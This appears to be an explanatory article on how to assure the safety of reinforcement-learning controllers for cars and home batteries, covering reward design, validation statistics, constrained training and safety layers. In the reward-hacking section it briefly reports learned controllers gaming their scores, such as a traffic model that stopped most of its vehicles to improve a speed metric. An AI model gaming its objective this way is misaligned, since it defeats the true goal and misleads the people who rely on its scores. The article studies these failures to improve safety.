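# Safety and Assurance of Reinforcement Learning in Driving and Home Battery Control

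## How reinforcement learning controls a car or a home battery

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and reward. The controller acts, a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the controller to raise the total score. Engineers define the score instead of specifying the correct action for every situation. RL became known through game playing and robotics. It now helps produce the software that drives some cars on public roads, and researchers have tried using it to decide when a household battery should charge or discharge.

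Both controllers make long sequences of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. They differ in most other respects. Driving software acts several times a second among people who never agreed to take part, while a battery controller acts about a hundred times a day and mostly puts its owner's money at risk. These differences considerably affect what anyone can know about the controllers' safety and how they can find it out.

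### States, actions and rewards

RL divides time into steps. At each step the controller receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) defines it as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. This definition allows the policy to vary its choices at random, which a controller must do during training to discover what different actions lead to. The policy is usually a neural network, a function with many numbers that training adjusts. In practice the controller rarely receives the whole state. For example, a car's camera can't show a child hidden behind a parked van, and a home's electricity meter can't register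 that the household plans to bake this evening.

Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions. (The cover of the standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*, shows trajectories of a simulated bicycle under RL control.) To compare trajectories, one needs a single number for each. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning* defines this number, the discounted return from step *t*, as

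$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ below 1, a reward soon counts for more than the same reward later. Chance also plays a part, since other drivers and clouds do as they please, so training aims at the expected return of a policy π from a state *s*:

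$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

This is the average return over everything that might happen from *s* onward while π chooses the actions. In RL, the best policy is the one with the highest such average. The average can be excellent even when a very rare outcome is terrible, and Imrie and colleagues point out that standard RL does not by itself account for the safety of the decisions along the way or the risks of exploring.

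Trial and error also takes many attempts. illuminem's *Training an Energy Decision Agent With Reinforcement Learning* describes a battery controller that chose among six actions once an hour. That allows 6²⁴ possible schedules a day, about 4.7 quintillion, which is too many to try them all. Its developer found the policy rather unstable during the first two million training steps, which would take about 228 years in a real house at one step an hour. Developers therefore train mostly in simulation, where a program computes the consequences of each action and a crash does no physical damage, and then move the policy to the physical system.

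After that move, the policy may be frozen or may keep learning. Driving software is generally frozen when it reaches customers. The developer trains, tests and releases a version, and every car runs it unchanged until the next update. Buildings use both arrangements, and Ruddick's (2026) doctoral thesis from Brussels, *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems*, includes several examples. Zhang and Lam trained a heating controller for an office on a calibrated physical model, then ran it in the building without further exploratory actions. Naug and colleagues retrained theirs offline whenever its performance fell. Ruddick's own controller for home batteries first learned to imitate a simple rule from three months of data, then kept learning while connected to real batteries, with deliberate random variation in its actions. Unlike a frozen policy, one that keeps learning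 changes after it has been tested.

### The two control problems

| | Car | Home battery |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy receives | Nearby road users and their speeds, lanes, signals, the route, the car's own motion | Household demand, solar output, state of charge, electricity price, time |
| What it chooses | A path for the next few seconds, or steering and acceleration | A charging or discharging power in kilowatts, often for the car charger too |
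| How often | Several times a second | About every 15 minutes |
| Typical reward | Progress and comfort, less penalties for collisions and traffic offences | Money saved, less penalties for breaking physical limits |
| Who supervises | The driver at Level 2; no human fallback at Level 4 | Usually nobody, until the bill arrives |

In a road car, planning software is commonly the second of three stages. First, perception software turns the output of cameras, radar and sometimes lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planner then proposes a path or an acceleration, and a conventional controller works the steering, motor and brakes to follow it. Some newer designs combine the first two stages in one large network that turns images into a path. Developers may use RL to train the whole planner or only to refine one already trained to copy human drivers.

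Imrie and colleagues train a simulated wheeled robot, much simpler than a car, to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying out of unsafe zones. The robot has three rings of sixteen sensors, one ring each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, with the sensors in each ring spaced 22.5 degrees apart. Each action is a pair of numbers that set the speeds of the left and right wheels. A road car differs mainly in that its obstacles include other road users, who decide for themselves how to move.

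The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving a system does, regardless of how its developers trained it. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and must always be ready to correct it. The car is only semi-autonomous, however long it goes without a correction. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person has to take over on request. At Level 4, driverless operation, the system does all the driving within a defined area or set of conditions, and when something goes wrong it must bring the car to a safe stop without human help. The same network could in principle serve at Level 2 or Level 4, but justifying Level 4 takes much more evidence because the system cannot rely on anyone in the car to correct its mistakes.

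In a home, solar panels produce direct current. An inverter converts it to the alternating current that the house uses, and the same unit or a second one converts in both directions for the battery. Inside the battery, protective electronics called the battery management system (BMS) keep voltage, current and temperature within limits. At a higher level, software called the energy management system (EMS) sets power levels for the battery, the car charger and perhaps other devices. If the home uses RL, the policy is part of the EMS. It can request 3 kilowatts from the battery, but the BMS can override the request to keep the battery within its limits.

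In the four test installations in Ruddick's thesis, the batteries hold between 3.55 and 15.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and the car charger draws up to 7.4 kW. Three of the four have a grid connection limited to 9.2 kilovolt-amperes, which for most purposes means 9.2 kW. The RL controller received seven numbers every 15 minutes: household demand, solar output, the state of charge of the home battery and of the car, the current hourly price, the hour and the day of the week. It received no forecast, whereas the controller in the illuminem article had twelve forecast values each for market prices, household consumption and solar output. The designer chooses what goes into the state, and a policy cannot respond to information left out of it.

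### Rules, forecasts and a decision at four in the morning

RL competes with two established methods of controlling a home battery, rule-based control and model predictive control (MPC). Rule-based control follows fixed, hand-written rules, most commonly to charge the battery when the solar panels produce more than the house needs and discharge it when they produce less. This rule is easy to inspect but does not account for future conditions. MPC uses forecasts of demand, solar output and prices for the coming hours to compute the cheapest schedule that respects the stated limits. It carries out the first step, then recomputes the schedule with fresh data. Its schedules are only as good as its forecasts and its model of the house. With RL, the planning happens during training, so choosing an action in use takes only a quick calculation from the current state.

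The differences between the three are easiest to see in a single decision. Suppose that at 04:00 the battery is empty and the wholesale price of electricity is 5 cents per kWh, and that at 08:00 it will be 15 cents. Ruddick finds a similar daily pattern in Belgian prices, with lows around 04:00 and 13:00 and peaks around 08:00 and 19:00. Under the contract in the thesis, the supplier adds 1.1 cents and 6% tax to the wholesale price, and transport, distribution and other charges add 11.4 cents. The household pays 17.9 cents per kWh at 04:00 and 28.5 cents at 08:00.

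Charging 2 kWh between 04:00 and 05:00 costs 35.7 cents. The battery loses about 5% when charging and another 5% when discharging, so it returns 1.8 kWh. Using that energy between 08:00 and 09:00 saves 51.4 cents, which leaves the household about 16 cents better off. At the time of the decision, however, there is only a cost, so a controller that compared immediate rewards would leave the battery idle. The usual rule would also leave it idle, because the sun is not up. MPC would charge if its forecast showed enough demand at breakfast. If the family turns out to be away, the energy stays in the battery and takes up room that free solar power could have filled at midday.

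Whether an RL policy charges the battery depends on the discount factor, γ. The saving comes sixteen quarter-hour steps after the cost, so training multiplies it by γ¹⁶. At γ = 0.99, the 51.4 cents count as 43.8, and charging is still worthwhile. The break-even value is about 0.98. Ruddick's controller used 0.7, a value from an earlier tuning study, which shrinks the saving to less than a fifth of a cent. A policy that perfectly maximised this return would refuse a profitable trade without malfunctioning, because it would be maximising a slightly different quantity from the one its owner cares about.

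Belgian households with a digital meter also pay for their highest quarter-hour of demand in each month, at €3.50 per kilowatt in this contract, with a minimum of 2.5 kW. If the battery charges while the car is charging and raises the month's peak by 2 kW, the household pays €7 more, about as much as 45 successful mornings bring in. Ruddick's reward included the energy costs and a €1 penalty whenever a safety layer, a separate component that checks each proposed action, had to correct the setting, but it left out the peak charge. Such a charge is hard to express as a reward because it depends on the highest quarter-hour of the month, not on any one step alone.

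The electricity tariff determines what the controller has to do. Ullner, Zharova and Creutzig (2025), in *Algorithmic Control Improves Residential Building Energy and EV Management*, studied German, Austrian and Swiss households on fixed prices, where buying power to store it loses money because some of the energy is wasted. The controller's remaining task is to use as much of the home's own solar power as possible. The researchers found that sophisticated algorithms could gain little in homes with a large battery.

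### What can go wrong

The main harm on the road is a collision, which may injure people outside the car. The other is an unsafe handover, in which the software reaches a situation it cannot manage and the driver is not ready to take over. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second, so it travels 60 metres while a driver takes two seconds to look up, understand the scene and act. Supervision at Level 2 is a safeguard only to the extent that the driver keeps watching, and long stretches of faultless driving give the driver reason to stop. Level 4 removes this handover, but the software must then handle any problem the driver would have caught.

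A single bad decision about a home battery is usually trivial. Running the battery at 3 kW for 15 minutes moves 0.75 kWh, worth about 21 cents at the morning price above. The exceptions involve the wiring or errors that repeat for months.

Overload comes first because it can start a fire. The car charger at 7.4 kW and the battery at 2 kW are each within their own limits, but together they draw 9.4 kW through a connection rated at 9.2 kW, even with nothing else in the house switched on. The BMS cannot detect this because it measures only the battery. The main circuit breaker cuts the supply if the excess lasts too long, as happened in one of Ruddick's test houses. A correctly sized and working breaker therefore prevents the wiring from overheating, whatever the policy does. But it also cuts power to the house, a lesser harm that can still be serious for someone who depends on medical equipment.

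The battery management system (BMS) protects the battery from overcharging, deep discharge and overheating by limiting the current or disconnecting the cells, regardless of what the policy requests. Designers usually also build the same limits into training. For instance, *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) classes any action that would take the battery beyond its limits as impossible and penalises it in the reward. The penalty means the BMS has to intervene less often, but the policy can still request such an action, which a working BMS would then block.

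Protective devices do not stop the slower harms. A policy that trades on every small price difference can wear a battery out early while staying within the permitted range, so the objective has to include wear. *Reinforcement Learning-based Home Energy Management with Heterogeneous Batteries and Stochastic EV Behaviour* (Yuan, 2026) counts wear as a cost and reports degradation costs 8.44% lower than under standard rules. A policy may also sell the last of the stored energy at the evening peak, an hour before a power cut. Outages are so rare in most training data that a reward based on price gives the policy no reason to prepare for them, so a householder who wants backup power needs a minimum reserve that the policy cannot use. Higher bills are the most likely harm. In Ruddick's 48-day comparison, electricity cost €216 under the RL controller and €172 under fixed rules.

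A car has no equivalent of the battery management system (BMS). A simple circuit can measure a battery's voltage, current and temperature and disconnect it if necessary, and a disconnected battery is normally safe. Whether a car collides depends on what other people do in the next few seconds, and stopping dead in a fast lane may cause a collision. Automatic emergency braking helps, but it cannot prevent every crash that the planner's decisions could cause. Showing that a car is safe therefore depends much more on showing that the driving policy itself is safe.

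### Where reinforcement learning is in use

Companies already use RL to train commercial driving systems. Momenta, which supplies driving software to carmakers, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, both combine it with imitation of human drivers and a good deal of conventional engineering, so it is hard to attribute any particular success or failure to RL.

For home batteries, RL remains mainly a research subject. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Battery Dispatch Optimisation* (Schonenberg, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Leiden University and Shell, presents it as a recent alternative to classical methods. Ruddick's literature search found 2,029 documents on RL in energy management, not far behind the 2,800 on MPC, but few studies test RL on real hardware. Ullner and colleagues list eleven earlier studies that apply one popular RL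 algorithm to homes, and cite only two as real-life experiments.

In SolarQuotes' *The Truth About 'AI-Powered' Home Batteries*, electrical engineer Finn Peacock examines the "AI" claims common in battery brochures and concludes that most products follow a list of fixed priorities. Better ones add machine-learned forecasts of demand and sunshine, but still use rules to decide what the battery does. Tesla and Sigenergy, a Chinese manufacturer, have added language models that explain what the battery is doing or offer advice, but do not set its power.

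No maker of home energy products appears to disclose RL as its control method. Zendure (2025) refers to "sophisticated AI algorithms" without naming them. TaiyangNews' *Sigenergy Launches AI Agent For Solar & Storage* reports that Sigenergy's newer home agent "continuously learns over time", which could describe RL or a forecast that updates every night. Make My House Green, a British service, says in *How does battery optimisation AI work?* that its software learns a home's habits and follows half-hourly prices, but doesn't name the method. According to ESS News' *Inside EcoFlow’s AI*, EcoFlow claims bill savings of 77.6% with its software against 58.3% for the hardware alone, but the figures come from its own simulated scenario. A manufacturer may well use RL without mentioning it, and neither buyers nor outside researchers who want to test the product could tell.

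### Validation, monitoring and accountability

People who ask whether a learned controller is safe may be asking about validation or monitoring. Validation means showing, before release, that a controller is good enough for a stated use, such as a particular car on particular roads or a particular battery under a particular tariff. The results apply to the version and conditions that the developer tested. Monitoring means checking the controller in service to detect changed conditions or problems not found during validation, and it is of little use unless a person or system can intervene in time. A daily check may be enough for a battery, but in a car problems must be caught within a fraction of a second, and at Level 2 the driver does much of the monitoring.

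Accountability determines which people or companies must explain a decision after harm has occurred, pay for the harm, and correct the fault. A complete monitoring log may show that a home battery was empty when the power failed because the policy had sold the energy an hour earlier, but not whether the manufacturer should have set a reserve, the installer should have offered one, or the householder should have asked for one. Accountability is harder to assign in a car with Level 2 automation, because the person who must supervise the car did not choose the manoeuvre and may have had only a second or two to prevent it.

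## Why a learned sequence of decisions is hard to certify

Validation would be simple if engineers could try a controller in every situation it might meet, but even a home battery controller whose policy receives only a few numbers can face too many situations to try in a house. Ruddick's controller received seven numbers. Dividing each of the five that describe power, stored energy and price into ten bands, and combining them with the 168 hours of the week, gives 16.8 million situations. At one decision every 15 minutes, a house would take about 480 years to pass through them all, even if none repeated.

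A computer could list the policy's action in each situation within minutes, but the list would not show which actions were safe. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, an earlier account of the Brussels tests, note that even a policy that has stopped exploring has no safety guarantee across all combinations of state and action. Nobody could write such a list for a car, because it works from camera images.

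### A high score is weak evidence of safety

A high reward is the first evidence a developer has about a trained policy, but it is evidence of safety only to the extent that the reward measures safety. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no definition of safety in the main automotive standards that a designer could use as a driving reward. Designers write their own formulas, and many subtract the same penalty for every collision, so scraping a bumper counts as much as killing a pedestrian. One remedy in the review is to make the penalty depend on the car's speed at impact.

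The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a reward gives 10 points per kilometre of progress and takes away 100 for a collision, while a parked car scores zero. A collision then cancels out 10 kilometres of driving, and a policy that crashes every 11 kilometres still scores higher than one that never moves. In general, driving beats parking whenever the average distance between collisions exceeds

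$$d = \frac{C}{r}$$

where *C* is the collision penalty and *r* the reward per kilometre. A designer who wants at least a million kilometres between collisions has to set the penalty at a million kilometres' worth of progress.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compared driving with staying parked under nine published driving rewards. Seven of them gave a higher total to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to a car left parked. The paper also calculated how far a car would have to drive between collisions to score the same as a parked car. For all nine rewards, that distance was shorter than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the US. Under the strictest reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still outscore a parked car.

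These rewards come from research papers, one of them about a racing game, and may differ greatly from those companies use. There is also a reason to keep the crash penalty low at first: an untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn only to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A policy can also be far safer than its reward requires, but then the evidence for its safety has to come from something other than the reward.

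Reward hacking makes the score even less informative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can make the true objective worse. It adds that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard driving score that compares a planned path with paths rated by people, but only at the points 3 and 5 seconds ahead. A path can therefore match a rated path at both points and stray from it in between. The developers added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds for training. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a traffic model improved its speed score by stopping most of the vehicles it controlled.

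The rewards for home batteries have the same weakness. Ruddick's reward subtracted €1 each time the safety layer corrected an action, while the early-morning trade in the previous section earned about 16 cents. Leaving discounting aside, that trade raises the expected score even if it has a 15% chance of being corrected. Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what would have happened without the correction, which the reward doesn't measure. The electricity bill doesn't measure it either, and the researchers had to track violations of the grid connection's limit separately from the cost. Over the tests, the RL controller exceeded the limit by 593.9 watt-hours in total, compared with 27.1 for a controller built as a decision tree.

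### Safety belongs to the trajectory

Engineers can use labelled photographs to test software that recognises road signs, because each answer is right or wrong by itself. Imrie and colleagues point out that "safe" is hard to define for a single action in a given state, so the analysis has to cover the sequence of steps. They therefore set requirements for their robot's whole mission, such as a limit on the time it spends in unsafe zones, rather than for individual wheel commands.

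A car is travelling at 30 metres a second with stationary traffic 90 metres ahead. It needs 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which leaves 15 metres, or half a second at its current speed. A planner that decides ten times a second can hold that speed for five decisions and still stop in time. Holding it for a sixth makes a collision unavoidable at that rate of braking. An engineer who checked the commands one by one would see six identical commands, the first of which was reasonable.

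RL can score a single action by its action value, *Q*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*), which is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy π from then on. This value depends on what π does later. Holding speed for another tenth of a second is harmless if the policy then brakes hard but disastrous if it doesn't, so an action's value under one policy doesn't carry over to another.

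For a battery, the relevant sequence can last a month. Under the Belgian tariff described earlier, a household whose highest quarter-hour so far that month is 2.5 kW pays €8.75 more if it draws 5 kW for 15 minutes. If it already drew 5 kW on the third of the month, doing so again adds nothing to the peak charge. The seven inputs to Ruddick's controller did not include the month's peak so far, so the policy could not distinguish these cases. The peak charge affects only the household's bill, but a reserve for power cuts also depends on a sequence of decisions, since several modest discharges can empty a battery when no single one would.

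Some designers respond by scoring the sequence. *Proactive Load-Shaping Strategies with Privacy-Cost Trade-offs in Residential Households* (2024) gives the reward for keeping the battery level steady only at the last step of each decision cycle. But a late reward makes it hard to tell during training which of many actions earned it. This tempts designers to add hints about good behaviour along the way, and Knox and colleagues found such hints in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed. The reward in one paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

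### Small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

A controller's actions affect the situations it faces next. Suppose a policy has learned to steer by copying careful drivers, who rarely come near the edge of the lane. A slight error takes the car towards the edge, where the policy has seen few examples, so its next action is less reliable and may take the car further out. This process is usually called compounding errors (*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, 2026).

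A short calculation shows how bad it can get. Let a drive contain *H* decisions, and let each carry a probability ε of a first mistake. In the worst case the policy never recovers, so a mistake at step *t* spoils all the steps that remain. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-t+1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

One minute of driving at ten decisions a second gives *H* = 600. With ε at one in 10,000, the bound is 18 bad steps. If the car can always recover from a mistake within five steps, the bound falls to 5ε*H*, or 0.3 bad steps. Doubling the length of the drive doubles this bound but quadruples the bound without recovery.

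The established remedy is DAgger, a procedure in which developers let the learned policy run, ask an expert for the correct action in the situations it reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a proof that DAgger removes the squared term when recovery is possible. When recovery isn't possible, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that consulting an expert cannot improve the worst case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves a version of the compounding argument for continuous actions, such as steering angles and battery power. These results concern worst cases, and practice is less clear. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) acknowledges that compounding errors and benefits from DAgger have appeared in many experiments, but suggests that some of the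 benefit may have causes unrelated to the length of the task.

RL has an advantage over imitation learning here because the policy trains on its own trajectories, including those that follow its mistakes. This advantage lasts as long as the simulator resembles the road. In home battery control, the effects of a mistake usually disappear by the next morning and cost a few cents, because a battery that charged at the wrong time soon ends up full or empty anyway.

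The same dependence on past actions makes a policy hard to test on recorded data. Developers have large amounts of data from human drivers or older controllers, and they can check what a new policy would have done at each recorded moment. But if the human braked for a pedestrian and the policy would not have, the recording doesn't show what the pedestrian would have done next. A policy may agree with the recorded driver 99.9% of the time and still crash, because the disagreements lead to situations outside the recording.

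Recorded household data are more useful because the weather, the price and the family's consumption would have been much the same with any controller. Engineers can replay them and recalculate the battery's state of charge. They can therefore test a new controller on winter mornings that begin with a full battery, even if the records contain few of them because the old controller only stored surplus solar power. This method stops working when people change their habits in response to the controller, or when so many batteries respond to the same price that they change it.

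### Retraining weakens earlier evidence

An engineer who edits one line of a rule-based controller can usually work out which decisions will change. This is harder with a neural network, because it uses the same parameters to respond to many different situations, and retraining adjusts them all together. If a developer retrains driving software because it passes cyclists too closely, its behaviour when merging onto a motorway may change as well. The earlier merging tests were run on the old policy, so their results may not hold for the new one.

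Developers can rerun simulated tests on every new version, but not a year of road driving. The new version will probably resemble the old one, so the earlier miles still provide some evidence about its safety, though how much is a matter of judgement.

The problem is worse for a controller that keeps learning in use. Ruddick's battery controller changed throughout its 48-day test, so a faultless first week would have been little evidence of how it would behave in the seventh. Freezing the policy solves only part of this problem. A safety argument rests on predictions about how and where people will use the system, and Bragg and Habli (2018) note in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that confidence in the argument falls when those predictions stop holding. For a battery controller, a new tariff or a second electric car can make those predictions wrong even if the policy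 stays the same.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a controller goes through *n* independent trials, each with the same unknown probability *p* of failure. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

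For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a house goes 365 days without tripping its main breaker, the upper bound on its trip rate is therefore 3/365 a day, so it could still average three trips a year.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. They treated each mile as a trial and used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless fleet has since driven distances on that scale, though with many versions of its software.

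The figure is much the same today. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the American road safety regulator, puts the rate at 1.10, which works out at 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. The full-year figure is the better benchmark because the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year.

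Even a safe car could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average American driver would have a 5% chance of covering 272 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 431 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

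Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths and so easier to study. The RAND report gives human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At those rates, the same formula requires 3.9 million failure-free miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Targeted simulation can also produce dangerous situations much faster than ordinary driving does, but neither simulation nor injury and crash data measure the death rate directly.

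At Level 2, where a driver supervises the software, a clean record is the result of both working together, so it can't show how either would have done alone. A driver who steps in early can keep the record perfect even when the policy is dangerous.

### An hour of driving and a year at home

The same calculation gives a very different result if each decision is a trial. A planner that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. A battery controller that decides every 15 minutes makes 35,040 in a year. Suppose each makes one wrong decision in a million.

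| | Car | Home battery |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 36,000 per hour of driving | 35,040 per year |
| Average time between errors | 28 hours of driving | 28.5 years |
| Errors per day among a million users | 36,000, if each drives for an hour | 96 |

A battery controller with this error rate would probably wear out its battery before making one mistake, and the mistake would usually cost a few cents. A commuter who spends an hour a day in a car with the same error rate would experience an error every four weeks. Nearly all of these errors would have to be harmless for the car to match the American road death rate, which is about one death in 130 billion decisions at RAND's average speed of 25 miles an hour.

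A fleet can make billions of decisions in a week, but that does not make testing easy, because the rule of 3/*n* requires independent trials and successive decisions are not independent. The view from a car barely changes in a tenth of a second, so a planner that misjudges a lorry at one step will probably misjudge it at the next. An error rate of one in a million could mean a single wrong decision every 28 hours, corrected by the next decision. The same rate could also mean two full seconds of wrong decisions every 556 hours, which is far more likely to kill someone.

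A year of home battery control includes 35,040 decisions but only one winter. Testing more homes helps less than it seems to, because their conditions can be similar. In the Brussels tests, all four installations had the same simulated household consumption and car-charging sessions, so a difficult evening affected all of them. Real homes differ more, but those in one region share weather and wholesale prices. If they also share a policy, an unusual price can cause the same mistake in thousands of homes on the same morning.

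It is hard to assign a single error rate to a frozen policy. Unless it deliberately randomizes its choices, it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so how often it fails depends on how often the roads or households produce inputs it handles badly. A rate measured in one city may not hold in another. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on the matching assumption in RAND's calculation, that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strigini still agrees with RAND's conclusion that, if accident-free driving is the only evidence, accumulating enough of it takes a very long time.

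### Human drivers and ordinary software

Nobody has proved that human drivers are safe either, and new drivers get a licence after a short test rather than 275 million miles of driving. Bragg and Habli argue that people often struggle with decisions about safety, that a wrong decision by a learned system does not always cause harm, and that such a system may do better than people in most situations. In *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, Strawn and Sokol (2023) describe similar testing guidance from the US Department of Defense, in which perfection is not the goal and accurate predictions of performance matter more. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that cars released early would improve sooner and save more lives overall, although a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry.

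This is a good answer to a demand for proof but a weaker one to a request for evidence, because there is a great deal of evidence about human drivers. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and the authorities count the deaths. Human failures are also more scattered. One driver falling asleep doesn't cause others to fall asleep, whereas a fault in a driving policy is present in every car that runs it.

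Engineers can read conventional code, trace a fault to a particular line and often limit the effect of a repair, all of which is much harder with a neural network. Conventional software still has faults, and no one can test a large program exhaustively. In Brussels, the model predictive controller suffered from implementation errors because it relied on accurate data from several sources.

The case for replacing the existing alternative with a learned controller is stronger in driving than in home batteries. Human driving kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, so a demonstrably better policy would be worth having even with many questions open. For a home battery, the alternative is a short list of rules that an electrician can read. In the Brussels tests, those rules kept bills about as low as model predictive control did, and lower than the RL controller, which was still learning,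 so a household gives up little by waiting for better evidence.

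## What can be proved: constrained training and safety layers

A proof can replace some testing. If engineers can prove that a controller never draws more than 9.2 kW from the grid, they don't have to monitor a house for years to check, provided that the house behaves as the proof assumes. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) sorts methods by what they guarantee. Soft constraints use the training objective to make violations less likely, probabilistic guarantees cap the chance of a violation, and hard guarantees exclude violations. The stronger guarantees require more knowledge of the system.

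### Limits on averages and on probabilities

A designer who puts a penalty for violations into the reward has to guess how large to make it. A constrained Markov decision process avoids the guess by keeping violations separate from the reward. The policy has to maximise its expected return while keeping the expected total of violations within a budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

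Here *c* is the size of the violation at each step, such as the energy drawn above the grid limit, and *d* is the budget. Training usually penalizes violations with a weight λ, which it raises while the average violation is over budget and lowers while it is under. The designer therefore sets the budget in physical units, and training finds λ. Krasowski points out that these methods are typically unsafe during training, especially in the first attempts of a randomly initialized policy.

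Even after training, the constraint limits only an average. Suppose the budget is 10 watt-hours a day above the grid limit:

| Policy | Energy above the limit | Daily average | Days over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 Wh every day | 9 Wh | 0% |
| B | 90 Wh on one day in 10 | 9 Wh | 10% |
| C | 900 Wh on one day in 100 | 9 Wh | 1% |

All three policies satisfy the constraint, but on its bad day policy C could draw 3.6 kW too much for 15 minutes, which may well trip the main breaker.

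A chance constraint limits how often the total violation *Z* exceeds the budget:

$$\Pr(Z > d) \le \eta$$

With η at 5%, policy B fails and policy C passes. A chance constraint therefore does not limit how bad the rare violations may be.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, simulated a home in Wellington, New Zealand, for a year and measured discomfort in degree-hours (one degree outside the comfort range for one hour). A controller trained with fixed penalties averaged 1.33 degree-hours a day, under the daily budget of 2, but exceeded the weekly budget of 14 in 29.6% of weeks. These figures are averages over five training runs, so some runs may have been much worse than others.

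Their own controller is meant to satisfy a chance constraint even if the household's driving habits change somewhat. Since RL can't easily train on a probability, they replace it with a stricter limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le d - \varepsilon L - \frac{B}{\sqrt{\eta}}$$

The term ε*L* allows for changed habits. It is the distance between the assumed and true trip patterns, multiplied by how sensitive the violations are to that pattern. The last term allows for bad luck, where *B* is half the difference between the largest and smallest possible values of *Z*. Any policy that meets this limit also meets the chance constraint.

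The proof is sound, but its condition is almost useless as written. With η at 10%, the last term is 1.58 times the whole range of *Z*. The condition can therefore hold only if the budget is larger than the worst possible total, and no policy could exceed such a budget anyway. The researchers replaced *B* with the standard deviation observed during training. This gives a workable training target, but the 10% is then an estimate.

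They tested the target by switching off the part of their safety layer that protects the car's charge. The controller then exceeded its weekly budget for undercharging in 12.7% of weeks, somewhat more than the intended 10%. A version trained on an ordinary average limit exceeded it in 65.4% of weeks, so the stricter training clearly helped.

With the full safety layer on, the car was never undercharged during the test year. The multiplier λ stayed at zero throughout training, so the constraints never changed the policy. With no safety layer, the car left home undercharged on about a third of days, so most of the protection came from the layer's corrections to individual actions.

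### Blocking and correcting actions

Shielding is the simplest kind of safety layer and suits policies that choose from a short list of actions. Before each decision, a program checks every action against a model and removes those that could break a limit. The policy then chooses from the remaining actions. For example, if a car can keep its lane, move left, move right or slow down, the shield removes "move left" when another car is alongside on the left. Krasowski describes a probabilistic version that blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. In experiments on simple grids, the shielded learners earned higher rewards from the start of training.

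A battery's power can take any value within a range, so there is no list to filter. Action projection lets the policy request whatever it likes and replaces a forbidden request with the nearest permitted one. Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023), in *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, write this as

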